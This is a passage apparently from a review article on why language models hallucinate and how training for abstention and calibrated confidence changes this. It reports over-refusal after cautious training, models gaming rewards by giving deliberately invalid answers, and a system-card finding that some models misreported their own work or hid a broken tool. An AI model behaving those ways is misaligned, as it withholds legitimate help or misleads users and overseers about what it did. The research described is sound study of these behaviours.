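The choice of questions matters as well. Huang and colleagues selected confident errors that recurred when they sampled again, while Orgad's probe helped most where the model's answers varied. The obscurity of the questions makes a difference even within a single method, as the ranks for PopQA and TriviaQA show. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the questions in *Inside-Out* were obscure too, and the models got only about a fifth of them right. To settle the matter, someone would have to take the confident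 errors from *The Alignment Paradox*, supply the right answers, and see how a probe ranks them.

Even if a model holds the right answer internally, it may be hard to extract. Huang and colleagues tried subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one, which should favour facts that emerge late in the network. In Mistral-7B, one setting corrected 22 of 200 confident errors but made 16 of 200 right answers wrong. Settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers corrected almost no errors.

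### How much is ignorance?

The results of *Inside-Out* allow a rough estimate of how many errors are failures of expression. These are averages over the three models:

| Way of choosing the answer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Probe's choice among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
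| Perfect judge's choice among 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

The models normally got 78.8% of the questions wrong. Given both the probe and the correct answer, they would still have got 68.0% wrong. On this measure, about one in seven errors was a failure to express knowledge the network had stored, and the rest appear to come from missing knowledge.

The last row, which counts every question with a right answer among the samples, is not a good measure of what the model knows, because some of those answers could be lucky guesses. A model that guessed an unknown birthday 1,000 times would hit the right date at least once about 94% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues also suggest that the right answers their probe failed to pick out may have been lucky guesses.

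The estimate could be too low, since a better probe might find more knowledge than a simple linear one. It could also be too high if the probe sometimes chose an answer from a database because it looked tidier than the random samples. The share would probably differ for well-known subjects, since the questions were deliberately hard and the study left out any for which every sampled answer was right. All three models had been tuned, so the figures don't show whether tuning hid any of this knowledge.

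In other hallucinations, the model more clearly has the right answer but doesn't give it. For example, an assistant may repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem even though it can name the author, or contradict a product table it was given. The experiments with invented people by Dang and colleagues probably show the same kind of failure, because familiar examples at the end of training brought back facts that had seemed lost.

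For obscure facts, the more common problem is that the model doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway. Its hidden states often contain a sign of this before it starts to write. Tuning that made better use of this sign could prevent many of these errors without teaching the model new facts. It would also make the model withhold some right answers, since even the probes at the end of the question ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time.

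## Training experiments on admitting ignorance

Experiments give some support to the idea that tuning on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination, and that training that fits what a model knows should therefore reduce it. If human preferences were to blame, reinforcement learning without human ratings should avoid the problem, but experiments show that hallucination can increase there too.

### Rewards without human raters

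Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems. A program gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the model could always abstain but scored 0 for doing so.

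They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. These included school mathematics problems that lack a necessary fact, factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and competition problems that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. In one of the altered competition problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the task is to find that number from the average of the rest. The first number of the list is not given, so many answers are possible. After the training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

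Refusals fell in all four models and on all three kinds of question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable school problems before the training and 8% after, a reduction of 73%. Shi and colleagues write that the reduction can exceed 80%.

Human preferences can't have caused this drop, because a program gave all the rewards. The scoring could have caused it by rewarding guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue. The training set also had no questions for which "I don't know" was the right answer. Preference tuning may still do similar harm in another way. Alibaba had already tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be an assistant, and that tuning may have taught it some of the caution it then lost.

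A similar loss occurs with ordinary factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". When the model answered from memory, its abstentions fell from 14.8% of questions to almost none. Correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.2, so about two-thirds of the lost abstentions in effect became wrong answers.

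When the model could read retrieved documents, the same training reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. The model became much better at finding the right answer, which outweighed its increased guessing. Rewarding only correct answers therefore removes abstention in both cases, but it increases false statements only if the model can't learn to answer the questions it used to decline.

The effect on stated confidence is less consistent. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no preference tuning, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The training questions came from HotpotQA and require facts from more than one paragraph. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, suggests that the model's average stated confidence rose from about 93%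 to nearly 100%.

Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell on HotpotQA, the training dataset, because its accuracy rose by more than its confidence. Outside HotpotQA, the ECE of OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B changed by no more than 0.01. Damani and colleagues found clear harm only in Qwen2.5-7B, and only outside the training subject, though their summary says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration.

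### Adding questions without answers

Shi and colleagues repeated their training with spoiled problems in place of 10% of the originals. For these, the program gave 1 point for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table compares models after training without and with the spoiled problems:

| Model | Refused: school problems without an answer | Refused: factual questions without an answer | Correct: GSM8K | Correct: AMC 2023 |
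|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. AMC 2023 is a competition with only 40 problems, so an 8-point drop there means about three more wrong answers. Some of these drops are probably noise. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most on AMC 2023, although it had hardly learned to refuse. It refused unanswerable questions reliably only when spoiled problems made up 30% of its training.

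Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward teaches something narrower. Suppose a model gives probability $a$ to a problem being faulty and would solve a sound version with probability $p$. An answer earns $(1-a)p$ points on average and a refusal earns $a$, so refusing is better when

$$a > (1-a)\,p.$$

A model that is certain a problem is sound has $a = 0$ and gains nothing by admitting that it can't solve the problem. The reward therefore teaches the model to detect faulty questions. A question about an obscure person's birthday isn't faulty, because it has an answer, so a model that hasn't learned the date still has an incentive to guess.

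The high refusal rates on factual questions are also hard to interpret, because all the answerable questions in the experiment were about mathematics. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would do very well on the factual test, so the 99% refusal rate could reflect either excessive refusal or good judgement.

### Labelling what the model doesn't know

If the problem is a mismatch between the training examples and the model's knowledge, developers can try to mark the mismatch in the examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a base model answer each training question once. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They then ran ordinary SFT on these examples.

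This method leaves the unfamiliar facts in the training set and changes only what the model learns to say about them. If storing new facts interferes with old ones, as some of the earlier experiments suggest, R-Tuning shouldn't prevent that. The labels are also rough, because a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the method will label those correct guesses as answers the model was sure of.

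Zhang and colleagues tested three early LLaMA-type models on questions that deserve a refusal because they rest on a false premise, mention an invented concept or have no known answer. They told the base model and the ordinarily tuned model that they could refuse. Each cell gives the share of refusals by the base model, by the same model after ordinary SFT, and by the same model after R-Tuning:

| Model | False premises | Invented concepts | No known answer |
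|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 10% / 2% / 87% | 7% / 1% / 96% | 19% / 5% / 91% |
| LLaMA-7B | 9% / 18% / 97% | 2% / 21% / 99% | 17% / 35% / 95% |
| LLaMA-13B | 24% / 6% / 96% | 5% / 2% / 98% | 28% / 12% / 97% |

R-Tuning's results show that tuning can control whether a model admits ignorance, but they don't show that earlier tuning caused the failure. In the table, ordinary SFT reduced LLaMA-13B's refusals by 16 points on the questions with no known answer, while R-Tuning raised them 69 points above the base model's. The base model would therefore have given most of the answers that R-Tuning prevented. Testing the effect of ordinary tuning requires comparing each base model with its ordinarily tuned version. Ordinary SFT lowered refusals in two of the models and raised them in the third.

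A model that refused everything would score 100% on all three kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured average precision, which reaches 100% if a model is more confident in each of its right answers than in any of its wrong ones. On MMLU subjects not covered in training, LLaMA-13B scored 77% after R-Tuning and 67% after ordinary SFT. On new subjects in another collection of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored 75% after R-Tuning and 78% after ordinary SFT, so R-Tuning doesn't always improve average precision on new subjects.

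Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that needs no correct answers to sort the questions. They sampled ten answers from the base model for each question and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This variant did better than the original in eight of twelve comparisons. Disagreement among samples can be a useful guide to a model's ignorance if developers measure it before tuning, because in other experiments tuning made a model's samples agree even when they were wrong.

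### Counting needless refusals

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023), which belongs to the same family of methods, proposes a measure that a model can't improve by refusing at random. The prudence score is the share of questions that a model declines among those it can't answer correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share it declines among those it could answer correctly before the training. The honesty score combines them:

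$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(S_{\text{prudence}} + (1 - S_{\text{over-consv.}})\bigr).$$

If the model that knows 600 of 1,000 birthdays learns to decline 300 of the 400 dates it doesn't know, but also declines 60 of the 600 it does, its prudence is 0.75, its over-conservativeness is 0.10 and its honesty is 0.825. If it refused 30% of all questions at random, its prudence and over-conservativeness would both be 0.3 and its honesty would be 0.5. A model that always answers and one that never answers also score 0.5 for honesty.

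The more common measure in later work, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. A weak model that gets 32% of questions right and 53% wrong scores −21, so it could raise its score to 0 by declining every question. The shares of right, wrong and declined answers are more informative than the single score.

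### A separate score for abstaining

*TruthRL* changes one number in the reward, so that a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. Answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts to name the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina:

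| Attempt | Reward without a separate score for abstaining | Difference from average | *TruthRL* reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regina | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Saskatoon | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Saskatoon | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| I don't know | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

With only two possible rewards, the training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as "Saskatoon". With three, it encourages both "Regina" and "I don't know". In a group of $G$ attempts with $c$ right and $w$ wrong, an abstention differs from the average by

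$$0 - \frac{c - w}{G} = \frac{w - c}{G},$$

which is positive when wrong attempts outnumber right ones. GRPO also divides these differences by their spread, which doesn't affect their sign. Wei and colleagues describe abstention as penalised in every group that contains a correct answer, but by this formula it is penalised only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

If all the attempts in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the group average and the model learns nothing from them. As Goldberg warned, training can make a model say "I don't know" more often only if it already says so occasionally. Wei and colleagues therefore used models that already abstained sometimes and prompts that allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

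They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other collections. These are the averages when the model answered from memory. The last two columns follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own tuning | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
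| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 36% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

For the third row, the researchers sampled the model's own attempts and kept one that reached the correct answer. If none did, they kept one that ended in "I don't know". This comes close to a direct test of capability mismatch, because the model never has to imitate an answer it couldn't reach. The resulting model gave far fewer wrong answers than the one trained only on correct answers, but slightly more than before the training. Matching the examples to the model's knowledge therefore avoided most of the damage from SFT.

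Even that comparison is confounded, because the model in the second row also seems to have stopped reasoning before it answered. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 16.3%, and unfamiliar facts about the world can't explain that drop.

In the fourth row, the questions labeled "I don't know" were those the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. Wei and colleagues call this R-Tuning too, although the original method kept the correct answers. Training on these labels led to less than half as many wrong answers as SFT on correct answers. But the share of answered questions that the model got right was no higher than before any of this training. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where this share rose from 27% to 46%, though the model then answered only about a fifth of the questions.

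Reinforcement learning with three rewards was much more selective about which questions the model declined. Compared with the two-reward version, it reduced wrong answers by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7 points. If the model had declined the same number of questions at random, right answers would have fallen by about 18 points. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the three-reward model declined 84.5%, while the SFT and two-reward models answered wrongly almost every time.

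Wei and colleagues also tried giving "I don't know" a reward of +1 on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. With the three-reward rule and retrieved documents, this made no improvement. The share of wrong answers was 18.9%, compared with 18.8% without the change. They suggest that the labels marking which questions the model didn't know went out of date as it changed during training. At least in this experiment, the penalty for wrong answers was enough without first testing what the model knew.

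### Setting the level of caution

Changing the reward for abstaining should move the threshold at which a model prefers to answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, an answer earns $2p - 1$ points on average. When an abstention earns $s$ points, answering is therefore better if $p > (1+s)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
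|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model changed in the predicted direction each time. Going from −0.5 to 0 removed almost seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Going from 0 to +0.5 removed fewer wrong answers than right ones. That tradeoff seems poor for most uses, though a developer of medical software might still accept it.

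Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG, the method reduced wrong answers from 27.1% to 18.2% in Qwen2.5-32B. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, wrong answers fell from an average of 28.6% to 21.0% across the four collections, with almost no change in right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 28.3% of the same questions wrong and about 65% right. The trained Llama model got only 51% right, but it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it declined to answer more often.

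### Preference data that favours the truth

Preference tuning can use the same kind of information if someone chooses the pairs for accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) does this with DPO and identifies the main difficulty as constructing pairs that encourage more factual answers. The accuracy pairs in *FLAME* follow the same approach.

For their own DPO comparison, Wei and colleagues preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one if the model could answer the question, and "I don't know" to one of its wrong answers if it couldn't. With retrieved documents, one round of DPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers only from 54.1% to 51.1%. They then repeated the process with new pairs from the updated model. Wrong answers fell to 31.7% after three rounds but rose to 42.8% after a fourth. Reinforcement learning with three rewards lowered wrong answers to 18.8%.

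The difference probably arises because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while GRPO scores the model's new attempts throughout training. GRPO can therefore keep adjusting the model's caution as its abilities change. The instability after the fourth round suggests that training on preferences for truthful answers doesn't guarantee a good result on its own.

Another approach, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), trains a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Wei and colleagues used it as a comparison. When answering from memory, Llama 3.1 8B gave 34.7% wrong answers after RLKF, down from 53.1%, but its right answers also fell from 32.1% to 24.9%. When the model had documents, wrong answers fell by a similar amount, and right answers fell by less than one percentage point.

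### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues trained models to do this by adding a penalty for misplaced confidence to the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The penalty is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions. The capital of Saskatchewan again provides an example:

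| Reply | *TruthRL* reward | Reward with the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Regina, confidence 0.9 | +1 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Regina, confidence 0.3 | +1 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Saskatoon, confidence 0.9 | −1 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
| Saskatoon, confidence 0.3 | −1 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |
| I don't know, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

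The average reward has slope $2(p - q)$ with respect to the stated confidence $q$, so it is highest when $q$ equals $p$, the answer's chance of being right. At that point the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$. A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence would not have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues showed this with a small game in which a model had to predict a random draw from five options. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and got none right, compared with 34.4% right under the Brier penalty.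 On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic penalty worked nearly as well as the Brier penalty.

With the Brier penalty, abstaining never scores better than a guess with honestly stated confidence, because the guess's expected score, $p^2$, can't be less than 0. If asked for a birthday it doesn't know, the ideal model would still name a date, but with a confidence of about 0.3%. The penalty therefore corrects false certainty but leaves the number of wrong answers about the same.

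The results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA were:

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) after training for correctness only. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues tested had lowered a model's confidence without improving this ranking.

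Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the correctness reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the combined reward to skip that analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, ECE on HotpotQA improved less, from 0.36 with the correctness reward to 0.23 with the combined reward.

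They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the *TruthRL* rule on a different scale, since doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives +1, 0 and −1. When they forbade the model to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. Apparently, a model that learns whether its chance of being right is above or below one half learns little about how far above or below it is.

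### What caution costs

The most serious side effect is refusing questions that a model can answer. After SFT with "I don't know" labels on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before SFT. None of the labels concerned mathematics, but the model had learned to abstain on obscure factual questions and did the same on problems it could mostly solve. The version trained with three rewards declined only 2.7% of these problems and got 84.6% right, so over-refusal depends heavily on the training method.

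Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to decline nearly every question if the program that checks its answers is too crude. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge whether an answer was correct. When they replaced that judge with simple rules, the trained model declined about 96% of questions on CRAG and got practically none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which would have made "I don't know" the safest reply.

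In the work on unanswerable mathematics, training on a larger share of unanswerable problems increased refusals and reduced accuracy. When these problems made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36% to 25%. Faulty labels may have contributed to the drop. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the supposedly unanswerable problems and found that about 13% did not meet their standard, so the training must sometimes have rewarded a refusal where an answer existed.

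Training a model to be cautious can make its answers shorter or longer. Rewards that penalise false claims can shorten biographies and plot summaries, as Kang and colleagues found with *Sam and Friends*. A model that reports its confidence has to write more. On HotpotQA, the model that analysed its uncertainty averaged 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the model trained only to be correct. Skipping the analysis reduced the average to 113, with the modest loss of calibration already described.

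Calibration also transfers poorly to new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 outside HotpotQA is much better than 0.46, but seven times the figure for the questions the model trained on. Damani and colleagues found that a model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. In another test, they gave a model examples of careful self-criticism before training it on mathematics. This version had the best calibration outside mathematics, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

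## Hallucination in released models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their commercial systems, but they report how often these systems make false statements, and outside groups test them too. These results are good evidence of how much released models hallucinate, but much weaker evidence of why they do.

### Right, wrong and declined

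Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 factual questions correctly. The first declines 50 of the others and gets 10 wrong. The second never declines, so it gets 60 wrong. A ranking by accuracy would show a tie, although the second model makes six times as many false statements. The table adds a third invented model, which knows much more but also never declines:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
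|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 50 | +30 | 17% |
| Guessing | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 | 100% |
| Knowledgeable, guessing | 90 | 10 | 0 | +80 | 100% |

The last column is the "hallucination rate" in some benchmarks, but other reports use that term for the share of all questions answered wrongly. The column measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. It is the same for the second and third models even though one makes six times as many errors as the other, so comparing two models requires more than one column.

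Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models nearly tie on accuracy, much like the invented example. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

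### OpenAI's reasoning models

The best-known rise in hallucination between releases came with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It compared them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
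|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and that the cause needed more research. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge.

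If the hallucination figures are shares of all questions, the numbers fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o1 answered 63 and o3 answered 92, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. About three-quarters of o1's answers were right, so o3 seems to have answered many questions that o1 was right to decline. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

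Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in the experiments that rewarded only correct answers. But OpenAI did not publish the rewards it used for o3, and o1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the rise. PersonQA is also an internal test. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could find no further details about it and doubted that the result deserved its many headlines.

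After this increase, OpenAI reported significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, released in August 2025, especially when the model reasons before answering. Errors then rose in GPT-5.1 Thinking and fell in GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to Aigazine, a news site relaying OpenAI's figures. The share of incorrect claims went from 1.1% in GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% and then 0.8%, and the share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then 5.8%.

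These rates are far below those on PersonQA because the prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are seldom as hard as a quiz on obscure facts. The share of responses with an error is higher than the share of claims that are false, partly because each response makes several claims. A response with eight claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, has nearly an 8% chance of containing an error.

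### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested the factual accuracy of its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on real conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported mistake. The improvement is largest at the settings where the model reasons least.

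OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. The selection may also exaggerate the newer model's improvement. Each conversation was chosen because an earlier model failed on it, so earlier models are likely to do worse on this set than on a fresh sample. Users can report only the mistakes they notice. Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made errors harder for people to catch, and a test built from user reports would miss the errors people don't catch.

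OpenAI also tested whether its models report their own work honestly. One test gives a model a task that normally requires a web search, but with a broken search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misreported what it had done or checked four times as often as Astra. As with the missing product entry in the simulated shop, the model's input in the search test shows that the information isn't there, so a failure is not a capability mismatch in the original sense.

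OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to prevent such behaviour, so ChatGPT users should see fewer failures than occurred in the tests.

### A benchmark with a penalty

Developers choose their own tests, so companies are hard to compare. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. Many other developers report only accuracy on SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intentions. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

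Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, applies the same net score to every developer's models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, describes the company's benchmark of questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or search tools, so they must answer from memory, and the researchers kept only questions that were hard for leading models. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines to answer every question scores 0.

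When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, most models would have scored higher by declining every question, which gives a score of zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Models reached similar scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's strong position at the time to a low hallucination rate, and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy.

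Scores have since risen a great deal. In the results for early November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaders on each measure were:

| Rank | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (lowest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (next setting down), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
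| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Command A+, 14% |

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. Results have improved since then even though the test became harder. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The hallucination rate here is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong, as in the last column of the invented example. Partly correct answers count as not answered correctly. The published figures are enough to work out how often the leading models were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong, which is 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions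 correctly, but Carbon gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Fable would be the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% also has a drawback. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means the model answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

A model can become more cautious without losing correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If Sol had answered 50% of the questions correctly and Astra 54%, Sol would have answered 46% incorrectly and Astra about 23%.

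Headline rankings may now slightly encourage such changes. According to Raschka, who tracks language models, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess would add 0.1 points to its index if right and subtract 0.1 points if wrong. Guessing would therefore raise its expected index only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

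### What an instruction can change

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund, and DeepSeek with a form of group buying. All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

A model might guess because it can't tell that it lacks the answer, or because it answers as if taking an exam in which a blank earns nothing. If the second explanation is right, telling the model that wrong answers lose points should reduce guessing. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first asked each question without any instruction about guessing, then asked it again with a scoring rule added, for example that declining earns half the credit of a right answer.

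For comparison, they also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives net scores per 100 questions, and the split in the second column follows from the published scores:

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, no instruction | Score, no instruction | Score, rule stated | Score, check only | Score, rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
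| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, but by very different amounts. If a model declined exactly the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its score would equal its number of right answers. GPT-5's score would then rise from 5 to 49, so its actual rise of 13 points was about 30% of that gain. The share was about 43% for Grok 4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Grok and Claude, stating the rule helped about as much as asking every question twice.

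The models were less able to follow stricter rules. They declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was told to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. So the models guess partly by default, which an instruction can change, but they also overestimate their chances of being right and therefore still guess too often when instructed not to.

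An instruction to guess worked far more completely. Kalai and colleagues ran the two small OpenAI models again and told them that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
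| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

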